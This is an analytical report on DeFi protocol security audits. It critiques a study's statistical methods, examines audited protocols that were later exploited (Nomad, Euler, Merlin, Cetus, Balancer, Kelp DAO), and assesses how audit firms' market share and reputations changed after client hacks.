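The Heckman correction adjusts for people selecting themselves into a sample. Landsman and colleagues first modelled which protocols bought any audit. Some protocols buy one even though their measured features make it unlikely, which suggests a hidden reason, such as a developer worried about the code. The method adds this information to the comparison of leading and lesser firms as an extra variable.

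After this correction, the 1,849 audited protocols showed no significant difference in the number of hacks or the amount lost between clients of the two groups of firms. The estimates suggested slightly more hacks for clients of leading firms, but chance could easily explain that.

This test corrects for the decision to buy an audit, but the choice of firm matters more here. It also works best with some factor that affects whether a protocol buys an audit but not whether it gets hacked. As described in the draft, the first step uses a protocol's industry, blockchain and other features, all of which may directly affect the risk of a hack. Without such a factor, the correction depends heavily on assumptions about how the hidden differences between protocols are distributed. The test's failure to find a benefit is therefore not strong evidence that there is none.

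#### The release of ChatGPT

The best result for the leading firms comes from another instrumental variable, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Landsman and colleagues reasoned that teams could now use AI to check their own code, which made an expensive auditor less valuable to them. They expected the biggest change among protocols with a public code repository on GitHub, because those teams were likely to have more technical staff.

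Protocols with a repository became 17 percentage points less likely to hire a leading firm, relative to other protocols. This was a large drop, since the average rate was only about 23%. Hacks then became more common among protocols with a repository, relative to the rest. If the switch away from leading firms caused the increase, those firms must have been preventing hacks.

The argument fails if ChatGPT affected hacks in any other way, and it could have. Programmers may have pasted in faulty code that ChatGPT wrote. Attackers may have used it to search for weaknesses, which would be easiest where the code was already on GitHub. Either would increase hacks among the same protocols that had stopped hiring leading firms, and anyone relying on the test would wrongly credit those firms with the earlier safety.

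Landsman and colleagues consider the assumption plausible because ChatGPT's release did not change the underlying flaws or hackers' motives in a way that depended on GitHub. But their own evidence makes this hard to accept. They found that programmers on open-source DeFi projects submitted much less code on days when ChatGPT was out of service, so the tool was changing how people wrote the code. In another of their tests, GPT-3.5 found 62.5% of known flaws in smart contracts, and the later GPT-4.1 found 84.2%. If teams used such tools to fix their code, ChatGPT reduced their risk directly. That would bias the test against the leading firms, whereas faulty AI code and AI-assisted attackers would bias it in their favour, and there is no way to tell which effect was larger.

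The estimate is also too big to take literally. On the usual reading of the model, hiring a leading firm would cut a 4% risk of a hack to well under 0.1%. No other evidence suggests that any auditor is that good. The sample contained 1,627 protocols, and only about 7% of protocols in the full data had a repository. If the same proportions held in the sample, about 114 protocols would have had repositories and perhaps five of those would have been hacked, so one or two hacks could change the estimate substantially.

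The draft also describes the reduction in losses as significant, but its table does not support this. The estimate is −5.488 with a standard error of 5.145, barely more than one standard error from zero.

#### The mix of blockchains

Teams choose whether to put their code on GitHub, and those that do may differ in other ways, so Landsman and colleagues added a test based on which blockchains each protocol used. They expected protocols on blockchains with more DAO activity before the study period to have less need for a leading auditor, because token holders were already watching. They scored each protocol on its mix of blockchains at launch. A protocol with 60% of its business on one blockchain and 40% on another would receive a 60:40 weighted average of the two levels of DAO activity.

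This design is a shift-share, or Bartik, instrument. The score strongly predicted whether a protocol hired a leading firm, and the researchers again concluded that leading firms reduce the likelihood of a hack and the losses from it.

The test is valid only if the mix of blockchains has no other effect on hacks, which is a strong assumption. Thefts are concentrated on certain blockchains, with 199 of the 218 in Beyer's data taking place on Ethereum or BNB Chain. If blockchains with more DAO activity also held more money and attracted more thieves, protocols there would suffer more hacks no matter who had audited them. The researchers also divided the blockchains into only four groups, which leaves few independent differences to compare.

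This test is also in some tension with the one based on the FBI notice, where Landsman and colleagues assumed that active token holders make a protocol more likely to buy an audit. Now they assume that active token holders make a leading auditor less necessary. Both could be true, since the tests concern different decisions. But if token holders are good at monitoring security, they will prevent some hacks themselves, which would violate the conditions of both tests.

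The draft's introduction states that leading firms are associated with fewer breaches across all of these designs. The Heckman correction found no such association, so only the two instrumental-variable tests support the claim. Their results agree, and it is plausible that some well-known firms do better work than average. But the evidence is weak and does not identify which firms those are.

### The version accepted for publication

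Landsman and colleagues' paper finds no significant association between having an audit at launch and either the probability of a breach or the losses from hacks. Lyandres (2024), one of the five authors, gives a more cautious abstract in *Auditing decentralized finance (DeFi) protocols* than the one in the October draft. Lyandres describes the study as "descriptive evidence", meaning that it reports patterns without claiming to have found their causes. The paper opened the programme of the Journal of Accounting & Economics' *2025 Conference* (2025) and is forthcoming in that journal.

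The October abstract also said that audits by leading firms were associated with fewer breaches and smaller losses. Lyandres's version omits that claim and says only that leading auditors and bug bounties "help sustain trust and resilience". The page shows an update on 12 May but no year, so it is unclear which abstract came later, and the omitted result may still be in the paper. Still, both abstracts report that audits in general make no detectable difference, while only one reports a benefit from leading firms, and that result depends on the tests with the most doubtful assumptions.

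## How did audited protocols come to be exploited?

Thieves who rob an audited protocol usually exploit something that the auditors did not examine. The most direct evidence is *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (2026), which covers 135 security incidents from the first half of 2026 and identifies the victim's earlier audits in 68 of them. The cause lay outside the scope of those audits in 46 cases (68%) and inside it in 20 (29%), with two unresolved. Auditors often defend themselves by pointing to scope, and these figures partly support them, but in the 20 in-scope cases the flaw remained after auditors had reviewed the relevant code.

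The failures fall into five kinds:

| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed flaw | The auditors review the faulty code but overlook or underrate the fault | Euler, 2023 |
| Later change | Programmers change or add code after the review | Nomad, 2022 |
| Gap in scope | The thief attacks a part that the auditors had not agreed to review | Kelp DAO, 2026 |
| Insider theft | The developers take the deposits themselves | Merlin, 2023 |
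| Stolen keys or deceived staff | The thief gets hold of the secret keys, or tricks the people who use them | Bybit, 2025 |

A single theft can fall into more than one category. Large protocols often hire several firms to review different parts of the code, so one firm may have missed a flaw that was outside another's scope.

### Nomad (August 2022)

Nomad ran a bridge, a service that moved users' assets between blockchains by locking them on one and issuing equivalent tokens on another. On 1 August 2022 hackers found a way to withdraw assets that weren't theirs, and within hours the bridge had lost about $186 million.

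A bridge has to check that each request for payment is genuine. Nomad's contract recorded which requests had passed this check, and unchecked requests had the default value zero. After an upgrade in June, the contract treated zero as approval, so it accepted unchecked requests. Rekt's *Nomad Bridge*, from the news site that supplied Beyer's list of thefts, explains that other people could also take money by copying an earlier withdrawal and replacing the thief's address with their own. Hundreds of near-identical transactions followed. Some came from people trying to rescue the money, and Nomad recovered about $37 million.

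Quantstamp had audited Nomad's bridge in June, but the live code was very different from what it had reviewed. In *You Could Have Found the Nomad Hack*, Luna Tong compared the two versions and found that auditors had seen only 18.6% of the live code in the file that checked messages. Quantstamp said Nomad had introduced the faulty code after the audit began. Tong works for Zellic, an audit firm with an interest in blaming unaudited code, but the comparison is mechanical.

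The audit may even have contributed to the flaw. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, later took action against Nomad's developer. Its complaint, *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc*, alleges that Nomad introduced the vulnerable code "in response to a security audit" and did not test it properly. Nomad's tests mostly checked that the contract accepted valid messages, and did not check that it rejected certain invalid ones.

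Quantstamp had also raised an issue that resembled the eventual flaw. After reading Nomad's response, it wrote in the report that it believed the team had "misunderstood the issue". It is unclear whether the June change was meant to fix that problem, but the published report contained a sign of trouble that a depositor would not have seen from Quantstamp's name alone. Nomad advertised the bridge as "security-first", and its social media account quoted the chief executive as saying "We're secure... period".

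Better preparation could have limited the damage despite the flaw. According to the FTC, Nomad had no emergency switch to stop the bridge. During the attack, the company relied on an engineer on a plane, who exchanged snippets of code with a colleague by chat. They shut the bridge down only after it was empty.

### Euler (March 2023)

In March 2023 an attacker drained about $197 million from Euler, a lending protocol on Ethereum. Rekt's *Euler Finance* counts six firms that had already audited the protocol.

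The flaw was in a function that let users donate some of their collateral to the protocol's reserves. Whenever a borrower gives up collateral, a lending protocol should check that the rest still covers the debt. Veridise, another audit firm, explains that this function skipped the check.

When a borrower can no longer cover a loan, a lending protocol sells the collateral at a discount to whoever takes on the debt. This discount let the attacker profit from giving away collateral. Within a single block, the attacker used flash loans to build up a large position, donated enough of its collateral to make it insolvent, and then liquidated it to collect the discount. The attack involved no false prices, so a review that concentrated on price oracles would not have helped.

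Euler had added the donation function in an upgrade, eIP-14, months before the theft. According to CryptoPotato, Omniscia, one of the auditors, said that the function was outside the scope of all its audits and that another firm had reviewed it. Sherlock, which sold both audits and insurance, accepted responsibility for missing the flaw in its review of eIP-14 and later paid compensation. For Omniscia, then, the theft resulted from a later change to the code, but Sherlock had reviewed that change and missed the flaw.

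The number of auditors is a poor guide to how carefully anyone has checked a given line of code. A user who saw six auditors' names could easily assume that all six teams had read the donation function, but at least one had not.

### Merlin (April 2023)

The developers of Merlin, a small decentralized exchange, stole $1.82 million from its users on 26 April 2023, days after CertiK finished auditing the exchange. The developers had copied the code from another exchange, Camelot, and given themselves the power to withdraw users' deposits at any time, according to The Block's *Crypto security firm vows refunds for victims of Merlin DEX scam*.

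CertiK had given Merlin a security score of 90, which promoters cited as a sign that it was safe. After the developers stole the money, CertiK cut the score to 38, as DL News' *Merlin’s $1.8m heist highlights role of code auditor CertiK* reports. Given the size of that cut, CertiK had evidently put little weight on the risk of theft by the developers when it set the original score.

CertiK defended itself by saying that private key privileges were "outside the scope of a smart contract audit", as quoted in IBTimes' *Certik Denies Responsibility, Issues Statement After Drawing Flak For MerlinDEX Rug Pull* (2023). But it also said that it had warned about them in the audit report's section on decentralization. These defenses are hard to reconcile. The warning was an extra service if the privileges were outside the audit's scope, but if they were within it, CertiK should have told users plainly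 that the developers could take everything.

Outside experts disputed how clear the warning was. Andy Zhou, the head of the security firm BlockSec, told DL News that the contract contained "obvious malicious logic" that the audit had not pointed out. Mikko Ohtamaa, the head of a trading protocol, said the report contained no warning of a master key that could empty the contract. Zhou's firm competes with CertiK, but the objection is serious because an auditor can see from the code that the owner can withdraw everyone's money, and can report this without knowing whether the owner is honest.

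CertiK's director of security operations replied that an audit is "not a stamp of approval". Less than a year earlier, CertiK had described the badges on its leaderboard as a "public symbol of trust".

Identity checks did not help much either. CertiK said that two members of the Merlin team had gone through its check, but two other core members had refused repeated attempts to verify their identities. After the theft, CertiK helped freeze $160,000 and promised a fund for the victims, but the fund ran into legal and practical obstacles. CertiK also promised to write clearer audit summaries, conceding part of its critics' case.

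Insiders had stolen from a CertiK-audited project before Merlin. In January 2022, the developers of Arbix Finance took $10 million, three months after an audit that marked all major and critical issues as resolved. CertiK said the contract the developers used was outside the audit's scope. A dishonest client can keep the dangerous part of a project out of the review and still display the auditor's logo.

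### Cetus (May 2025)

Cetus is a decentralized exchange on the Sui blockchain. On 22 May 2025, a thief took about $223 million from it, six weeks after Zellic finished auditing it.

Users of such an exchange deposit tokens in shared pools that other people trade against. When a user asks for a share of a pool, the contract calculates how many tokens the user must deposit. Cetus's calculation involved very large numbers, and a computer stores each number in a fixed amount of space. A result too big for that space loses its leading digits, just as a six-digit odometer goes from 999,999 back to zero.

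Dedaub's *The Cetus AMM $200M Hack* (2025), an analysis by another security firm, traces the theft to a faulty overflow check. The contract multiplied a number by 2⁶⁴ and stored the result in 256 bits, which works only if the original number is below 2¹⁹². The check was meant to reject larger numbers, but a programmer had set its limit about 2⁶⁴ times too high, so it stopped almost none of them. When the thief requested an enormous share of a pool, the result overflowed and the contract charged only a single unit of one token. The thief then exchanged the share for other people's deposits.

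In early 2023, the auditing firm OtterSec had reviewed a version of Cetus for a different blockchain, Aptos, and noticed that this multiplication had no safety check. It recommended adding one, which solved the problem on Aptos. When the team adapted the code for Sui a couple of months later, the team gave the check the wrong limit. OtterSec and a second firm, MoveBit, audited the Sui version without finding the mistake.

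Zellic reviewed Cetus from 12 March to 8 April 2025, and *CetusProtocol* (Lee and Hwang, 2025) reports three findings, all informational. Dedaub suggests that the mathematical library may have been out of scope, or that the auditors may have worried less about overflow because Sui supports 256-bit numbers directly. The auditors may therefore have missed the flaw, or their scope may have excluded it, and the explanation may differ from one auditor to another.

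Cetus blamed a flaw in an open-source library and insisted that this was not the arithmetic error flagged in an earlier audit, according to The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library*. Neither point would have reassured depositors, because their deposits depended on that library as much as on Cetus's own code, and three audit firms had reviewed versions of the exchange on Sui or Aptos before the theft.

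### Balancer (November 2025)

Balancer, another decentralized exchange, had an even longer audit history. On 3 November 2025, attackers took more than $100 million from it on nine blockchains. Other projects that had copied its code also lost money. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts total losses at over $125 million, of which owners reportedly got back about $45 million.

The flaw was a rounding error. Contracts record amounts in whole units, which are so small that losing a fraction of one normally doesn't matter. But one of Balancer's functions always rounded down, even when it calculated how much a trader was taking out of a pool. The attacker repeatedly took out 17 units at an exchange rate of about 1.058. The contract should have counted this as 17.99 units but rounded it down to 17, so it undercharged for the trade.

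An error of less than one unit is negligible in a pool that holds billions of billions of units. The attackers therefore reduced the pools to tiny balances, using tokens that Balancer let them owe until the end of the transaction. They then repeated the trade many times and kept the accumulated difference.

Four audit firms had worked on this version of Balancer. Three of them published accounts after the theft, which show how close they had come to the flaw:

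| Firm | When it reviewed the code | How close it came |
|---|---|---|
| OpenZeppelin | February–March and August–September 2021 | Reviewed older types of pool, without the flaw |
| Trail of Bits | October 2021 | Reported the rounding problem in a related type of pool, but could not tell how serious it was |
| Trail of Bits | September 2022 | Reviewed the vulnerable pools, but with a mathematical library out of scope |
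| Certora | June–September 2022 | Reviewed the vulnerable pools and missed the flaw |

OpenZeppelin has the clearest defence. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), writing for the firm, list the exact commits it reviewed and show that Balancer added the vulnerable pools outside those audits. In the code OpenZeppelin reviewed in early 2021, a programmer had explained in a comment that the rounding was safe unless someone changed a related function, and the new pools changed that function.

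Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) acknowledges that the attackers used a vulnerability the firm had reported four years earlier and rated "undetermined severity". The firm had recommended thorough fuzzing to check the direction of rounding throughout the code. A year after reporting the vulnerability, it reviewed the pools that the attackers would later rob, but the review explicitly excluded the library named in the earlier warning. Trail of Bits recorded the exclusion in its report, where a programmer could find it but most depositors would not.

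Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022) includes the main contract for the vulnerable pools in its scope. Two researchers read the code, and Certora used formal verification to prove that it obeyed certain rules. One rule was that nobody could create new shares in a pool without adding assets to it. Certora admits in *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) that its rules were "not strong enough to detect the rounding error". It had no rule that a trader could not profit by swapping one token for another and back again. To make the proofs manageable, it had also replaced some of the arithmetic with simpler versions, which can hide small rounding errors.

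Certora's proofs may have been sound and still offered no protection, because a proof covers only the rules someone wrote down. Readers would not learn of this limit from the words "formally verified" on a website.

Balancer also shows how an audit can lose value while the code stays the same. Trail of Bits says that in 2021 few people in the industry considered rounding a serious risk. Attackers then used rounding errors to rob Hundred Finance in 2023 and Sonne Finance in 2024. Trail of Bits rated the arithmetic in one type of Balancer pool "Moderate" in 2021 and says it would now rate such code "Weak", but the old reports and logos did not change.

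Many of the exploited protocols had old audits. In the 20 cases from early 2026 where the cause was within the audit's scope, the most relevant audit was typically 18 months old, according to *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset*. Eight of these audits were at least two years old, but three were less than six months old, so keeping audits up to date would not have prevented every theft.

### Kelp DAO (April 2026)

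Kelp DAO issues a token called rsETH, which users could move between blockchains over a bridge. On 18 April 2026, attackers took $292 million worth of it. The attack involved no known flaw in the code.

The bridge relied on LayerZero, a service that carries messages between blockchains. Before a contract acts on a message, one or more independent verifiers confirm that it is genuine. LayerZero recommended using several, but Kelp DAO used one, a common default.

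By LayerZero's account, the attackers took control of two of the computers that supplied this verifier with data and knocked others offline by flooding them with traffic. The verifier then confirmed a deposit that had never happened, and Kelp DAO's contract released 116,500 rsETH, as designed. The attackers used most of it as collateral at Aave, a large lending protocol, and borrowed $190 million. Aave's contracts also worked correctly, but Aave faced between $123 million and $230 million in bad debts.

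OpenZeppelin argued that no audit would have caught the problem, because auditors do not typically examine how a client configures outside services or what happens when those services fail. Runtime Verification, another audit firm, agreed in *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) that everything on the blockchain was clean by conventional standards. OpenZeppelin's article also advertises its own continuous reviews and risk assessments, which cover the configuration and failure of outside services.

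OpenZeppelin is right about audits as firms usually sell them, but an outside reviewer could have found the decisive weakness by asking how many verifiers the bridge used. Auditors left this question out by convention, not because it was too hard. LayerZero acknowledged the danger after the theft, when it announced that it would stop confirming messages for any service with only one verifier.

### Stolen keys and deceived staff

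In other cases a thief needs only the secret keys, or the cooperation of somebody who has them. The Bybit theft is the largest example. The exchange stored customers' money in a contract that required several staff to approve a transfer, and the thieves used phishing to get them to approve a disguised upgrade of that contract. Beyer notes that the contract had been audited, but the interface the staff used to approve transfers had not.

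The number of keys can matter more than the quality of the code. Harmony's bridge, which also had an audit, lost $100 million in June 2022 after thieves compromised two of the five keys that controlled it. An auditor can confirm that the code requires two signatures, and can object that two is too few, but can't tell from the code whether both keys are on poorly protected computers.

Thieves switch between methods as opportunities arise. In its monthly summaries for 2026, Quantstamp attributes the June and July incidents largely to compromised keys. Price manipulation was the main cause in August, accounting for 53% of the $255 million lost, and in September attackers targeted the systems that approve transactions.

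### What auditors find and what thieves use

Beyer's larger study classifies 23,818 findings from the public reports of 22 audit firms and compares them with the causes of the 218 thefts described earlier. The results make a case for wider security reviews, a conclusion that favors the interests of Beyer's employer, an audit firm.

| Type of problem | Share of audit findings | Share of money stolen |
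|---|---|---|
| Errors in the logic of the service | 14.6% | 3.8% |
| Access control (who may call each function) | 9.8% | 12.8% |
| False or manipulated prices | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| Reentrancy | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Stolen private keys | Negligible | 24.4% |
| Phishing and other deception | Negligible | 19.5% |

Beyer attributes 49.6% of the stolen money to causes outside the protocol's own code, including attacks through suppliers and votes on how to run the protocol. The claim that code audits miss half the problem comes from this figure.

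The figure is sensitive to a few large thefts, and falls to about 38% without Bybit. It was 17% in 2022, when flaws in bridges caused several of the biggest losses, and between 66% and 75% in each of the next three years. It also covers all 218 victims, fewer than half of which had an audit, so it reflects the risks to crypto projects in general more than the failures of audits.

The mismatch in the table could arise even if auditors look for the right things, because a thief can't use a flaw that the client has fixed. If auditors caught every error in a service's logic and clients fixed them all, such errors would make up a large share of findings and none of the losses. Another possible explanation, less flattering to auditors, is that many of the flaws they find would never have interested a thief. Beyer cites earlier research in which attackers had exploited fewer than 2% of 23,327 contracts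 that software tools had flagged as vulnerable. The data can't separate the two explanations, and Beyer warns against treating the findings and the thefts as samples of the same thing.

Audit reports hardly ever mention the weaknesses that lead to thefts of private keys, so auditors cannot have prevented many of these thefts by finding and fixing those weaknesses.

Beyer claims, more doubtfully, that nine of the 12 largest thefts from audited projects had causes outside the usual scope of an audit. One of the nine must be the $80 million theft from Fei/Rari, which Beyer's own table attributes to reentrancy, a code flaw that is one of the first things auditors look for. Two more are debatable. The BNB Bridge attacker exploited a fault in how software checked proofs, though the fault was not in the audited contract. The Beanstalk attacker borrowed enough tokens to win a vote, which was possible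 only because of the protocol's voting rules. The other six thefts were caused by stolen keys, deceived staff or a supplier's lost passwords.

Beyer describes the remaining three, Nomad, Euler and Qubit, as cases where the faulty code was newer than the audit, outside its scope, or in a path that the reviewers had "not fully enumerated". "Not fully enumerated" is a mild way of saying that the reviewers missed a flaw, and it fits Sherlock's review of Euler. The list also omits Cetus and Balancer, although both were audited, had flaws in their code, and lost more than Fei/Rari. A fairer summary is that about half of the largest cases had nothing to do with code.

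### Is scope a good defence?

The scope defence looks even stronger by value of losses than by number of cases. Causes outside the scope accounted for 94% of the losses in the 68 cases in *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset*. Most of those out-of-scope losses came from Kelp DAO and another protocol, Drift, which lost $285 million. Without those two, the share falls to 72%. The comparison lacks the audit history of the other 67 incidents, which might show a different pattern.

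It would be unfair to blame an auditor for code it never saw, and the pools OpenZeppelin audited did not contain Balancer's flaw. Auditors can also point out that nobody hears about the thefts they prevent. Brener and colleagues say that OpenZeppelin alone has found more than 700 critical and high-severity flaws before launch, but that is the firm's own count, and it doesn't show how many a thief would have found.

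The client and the auditor agree on an audit's scope, and both have reasons to keep it narrow. Leaving out a library lowers the client's bill, and a narrow scope gives the auditor fewer chances to be wrong. Trail of Bits reviewed Balancer's pools but not a library that the pools' calculations depended on.

Hiring several firms can make the problem worse. Balancer's four auditors each had a different scope. When work is divided this way, each firm can truthfully say after a theft that the flaw was another firm's responsibility, or nobody's. Brener and colleagues acknowledge that context can also be lost when firms review a protocol in isolated pieces. They recommend a long-term partnership with at least one auditor. OpenZeppelin sells that service, but its commercial interest doesn't make the diagnosis wrong.

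The scope defence is weak mainly because it depends on information that users rarely see. A report states the scope, usually as a list of files and a commit that mean nothing to most depositors. Depositors do see the badge, but it seldom mentions the scope. OpenZeppelin, itself an audit firm, complains that the industry has often treated "audited" as a synonym for "secure". Audit firms benefit from that confusion whenever a client pays more for the logo than for the review. A narrow scope may well clear an auditor of carelessness, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the badge misled depositors about how much the auditor had checked.

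Stating an audit's scope more clearly is technically possible. Tong's tool measures how much of a protocol's live code auditors have covered, and it gave almost 100% for Stargate, another bridge, but 18.6% for the critical file at Nomad. A badge showing that number and the audit date would have warned Nomad's depositors weeks before the theft. Kelp DAO's depositors would still have been uninformed, because even complete coverage of the code would not have revealed that the bridge depended on a single verifier.

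## Did audit firms lose business after their clients were hacked?

Leading audit firms seem to lose business after hackers steal from one of their clients, but there is little sign that the loss lasts. Landsman and colleagues estimate that such a firm lost about 4.2 percentage points of market share within three months, roughly a fifth of a leading firm's average share. They found no significant loss after six or twelve months. However, the estimate comes from only six firms, and some of the fall may have had causes other than damage to their reputations.

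A theft can also bring business to the largest auditors, because hacked protocols tend to hire them afterwards. So one firm may lose customers while the leading firms as a group gain them.

### The loss of market share

The six firms are CertiK, PeckShield, Hacken, Halborn, Quantstamp and SlowMist. For each month, the researchers recorded each firm's share of audits and whether one of its clients had suffered a hack. They then checked how the firm's share three, six and twelve months later was related to the hack, using this regression:

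later market share = β × HACKED + the firm's usual share + an adjustment for the month + chance

HACKED equals 1 after one of the firm's clients is hacked and 0 otherwise, so β is the change in share associated with a hack. The firm's usual share accounts for lasting differences, such as CertiK being larger than Halborn. The monthly adjustment accounts for anything that affects all six firms equally, such as a wave of new competitors.

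The results below include 95% ranges, calculated from the published standard errors with a wider margin than usual because there are only six firms.

| Time after the hack | Estimated change in market share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | −4.2 points | −8.1 to −0.3 |
| 6 months | +1.6 points | −1.7 to +4.9 |
| 12 months | −1.6 points | −6.2 to +3.0 |

The three-month loss could be large or almost nothing. The later results are compatible with a full recovery but don't prove one, because the range after a year still includes a loss of six points, more than the estimated loss after three months. The estimate also goes from negative to positive and back, which looks more like noise than a steady recovery. Giving more weight to audits of protocols with larger deposits again showed a loss of 4.2 points after three months and no significant effect later.

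Landsman and colleagues get "a fifth" of a firm's share by dividing the 4.2-point loss by an average share of 20%, but six firms can't average 20% of the same market, because their shares would add up to 120%. The 20% may describe only the firms that were in the top three at the time. For a firm with 8% of the market, a loss of 4.2 points would be about half its share.

A firm can lose market share and still gain clients. A firm with 20% of a market of 100 audits has 20 clients. If its share falls to 15.8% while the market grows to 150 audits, it has about 24. The number of auditors and protocols grew quickly over this period, so some firms may have lost share while their sales rose.

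The size of the theft seems to have surprisingly little effect on the auditor's market share. According to the draft, doubling the money stolen lowers that share by another 0.2 points. But the coefficient in its table applies to the natural logarithm of the loss, which implies about 0.14 points. A $100 million theft would therefore lower the auditor's share by only about half a point more than a $10 million theft. The effect of theft size is also significant only at the loose 10% level.

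### Is it really a penalty?

A firm's market share could fall after a hack even if no customer cared about the hack. Suppose an auditor reviews twice as many new protocols as usual for a few months. Most hacks in the data happened within six months of launch, so thefts from its clients would probably peak soon afterwards, as its market share returned to normal. The regression would count that return as business lost after a hack. Adjusting for the firm's usual share does not solve this problem, because the busy period is a temporary rise above it.

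The method may also count some losses twice. It effectively compares the hacked client's auditor with the other five firms, but many customers who left that auditor would go to those firms. If the auditor lost 3.5 points and the other five gained 0.7 points each, the measured difference would be 4.2 points, although the auditor lost only 3.5.

Frequent hacks make the timing hard to interpret. Between March 2021 and January 2022, at least five protocols with a CertiK audit lost $10 million or more: Paid Network, Spartan Protocol, Venus, Vee Finance and Arbix Finance. A date three months after one incident could be only a few weeks after another. The draft is also unclear about how long HACKED stays at 1 after each theft, which matters a great deal when losses are this frequent.

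The choice of firms probably makes auditors look more resilient than they are. All six were among the top three in the market at some point, which excludes any small auditor that lost its customers after an early failure. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens to an auditor with only a dozen clients and no established reputation.

### Three firms after the Poly Network hack

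Landsman and colleagues also compare how three firms fared after the Poly Network theft of August 2021. They suggest that an auditor's public response affects how well it recovers.

| Firm | Response to the hack | Market share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| CertiK | Published a technical explanation within 48 hours | Fell from about 35% to 25%, then recovered and strengthened its lead |
| PeckShield | Posted live updates on Twitter and tracked the stolen money | Recovered only partly, settling at about 5–10% |
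| Hacken | Reassured clients privately | Fell from 15–20% to below 5% |

In their account, even the hacker credited CertiK with uncovering important details. Lyandres is more cautious in the abstract but still writes that effective crisis management may reduce an auditor's losses.

However, it is not clear that all three firms had audited Poly Network. Landsman and colleagues say they had, in the caption to their chart of market shares. But one public list of DeFi thefts names only CertiK and NCC Group, another security company, as Poly Network's auditors, and a second list describes it as unaudited.

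CertiK had a business connection to Poly Network through Ontology, a blockchain project with which it announced a partnership. Neo lists Ontology among Poly Network's founding members, alongside Switcheo and Neo itself. The partnership doesn't show that CertiK audited the bridge. CertiK's *Poly Network Exploit*, an account with screenshots from December 2022, attributes the exploit to poorly managed access rights between two of Poly Network's contracts. It does not mention any earlier audit by CertiK, which readers would have wanted to know about if CertiK had audited those contracts.

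The comparison is meant to show how auditors recover from a failure. If PeckShield and Hacken had no part in the audit, customers had no failure to punish them for, and something else must explain the decline in their shares.

Other firms besides these three also responded. BlockSec (2021) published an analysis on 11 August, the day after the attack. It first suspected a leaked key or a fault in the signing process, then corrected itself a day later. rekt.news' *Poly Network*, written while the hacker was still returning the money, credits SlowMist and BlockSec for information and names none of the three firms in the comparison. CertiK may have written the most thorough report, but it was not unusually fast.

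There is some evidence that responding well to a hack attracts business. SlowMist later became one of the leading auditors. BlockSec later audited Poly Network, and its *security audit report for poly contracts* lists three non-critical issues in Poly Network's core contracts. The report is undated, but it mentions support for Aptos, a blockchain that launched in October 2022, so the audit probably took place more than a year after the hack. Both firms may instead have won this business because they were good at finding flaws, which also made their analysis of the hack useful.

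Other events could explain the changes in market share just as well:

- PeckShield had audited Popsicle Finance, which lost about $20 million on 3 August 2021, a week before the Poly Network hack. Some of PeckShield's decline may have been a reaction to that theft.
- Hacken has Ukrainian roots, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine six months after the hack. The war may have made it harder for Hacken to regain its share.
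- CertiK raised $88 million in April 2022 at a valuation of $2 billion, which gave it far more to spend on staff and marketing than most competitors had.

CertiK also recovered despite another failure. Vee Finance, which it had audited, lost about $34 million in September 2021. Either CertiK handled Poly Network well enough to outweigh this, or its customers paid less attention to hacks than the comparison assumes.

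Poly Network is an unusual case for judging how angry customers get after a hack, because the hacker returned the money. According to CertiK, Poly Network had regained access to all the users' assets within two weeks. An auditor may find it much harder to win back trust with a well-written report when its client's depositors have permanently lost everything.

### The auditor's other clients

An audit is worth buying partly because the auditor's name reassures depositors. If a theft from one client makes the name less reassuring, the auditor's other clients should suffer too. Knechel and colleagues found that they do, at least for a few days.

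They began with 267 reported breaches and kept 28 that cost at least $1 million and for which they had data on deposits. The breaches took place between April 2020 and June 2022. For each one, they measured how deposits changed from the day before the breach to seven days after. They compared protocols that the breached protocol's auditor had reviewed in the previous 180 days with recent clients of other auditors. They excluded scams in which the developers ran off with the money, since those did not involve a flaw in the code.

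Knechel and colleagues also checked whether the result held when they changed the method, such as by using a longer or shorter period or handling extreme values differently. The estimates from six of these checks are below. The baseline for the first two rows appears to be protocols without a recent audit.

| Group of protocols | Change in deposits, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The hacked protocols | 23 to 35 lower than the baseline |
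| The same auditor's other recent clients | 4.4 to 9.0 lower than the baseline |
| The same auditor's other recent clients, compared with clients of other auditors | 2.6 to 6.0 lower |

A protocol with $100 million in deposits would lose $2.6 million to $6 million more if it shared an auditor with the victim than if it used a different auditor. The difference was statistically significant in all six checks. Because these losses fall on clients that had nothing to do with the theft, protocols have a reason to avoid an auditor whose clients are repeatedly robbed.

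The figures also imply that clients of other auditors did worse than the baseline, by about two to five points. Some depositors may have lost confidence in audits in general, not just in one firm. But audited protocols differ from unaudited ones in many ways, and their depositors may withdraw faster during a scare.

The extra loss for the same auditor's clients could have causes other than reputation. Auditors often specialise in certain blockchains, so an auditor's clients may share a blockchain with the victim and lose deposits when users leave that blockchain. The clients may also have copied the same code as the victim, which would give depositors good reason to worry regardless of who audited it. The researchers adjusted for changes in crypto prices and for each protocol's age, size and quality rating, but they do not list its blockchain among their adjustments.

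Several of the breaches also coincided with wider trouble in crypto markets. Pancake Bunny lost money on 19 May 2021, the day of a severe crash in crypto prices. Venus lost $1.4 million on 13 May 2022, during the collapse of TerraUSD, and its deposits fell by 35% around that time, most of which the breach can't explain. The 28 breaches took place on only 25 dates, and the standard errors don't account for unrelated protocols moving together on the same day, so they probably understate the uncertainty in the results.

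#### Token prices

After a hack, the tokens of the auditor's other clients fell by an estimated 2% or so, but the fall was not statistically significant, with a margin of error from a 6% fall to a rise of almost 2%. The difference from other auditors' clients was less than one percentage point and could easily be due to chance. The hacked protocols' own tokens fell by about 20%, so the method could detect a large effect.

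Deposits may react more because depositors have the most to lose from another theft, and many can withdraw their money within minutes. Token holders may not expect a week of withdrawals to affect the token's long-term value. The two results would also be consistent if most of the deposits soon came back, but the study tracks deposits for at most nine days after the breach.

#### Attention after a hack

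In the week after a client's breach, Twitter mentions of the auditor rose by about 30%, though the increase was significant only at the 10% level. The auditor's own posts did not change noticeably.

When Knechel and colleagues link mentions to token prices, they treat the mentions as advertising, but some may be complaints about a client that has just lost its depositors' money.

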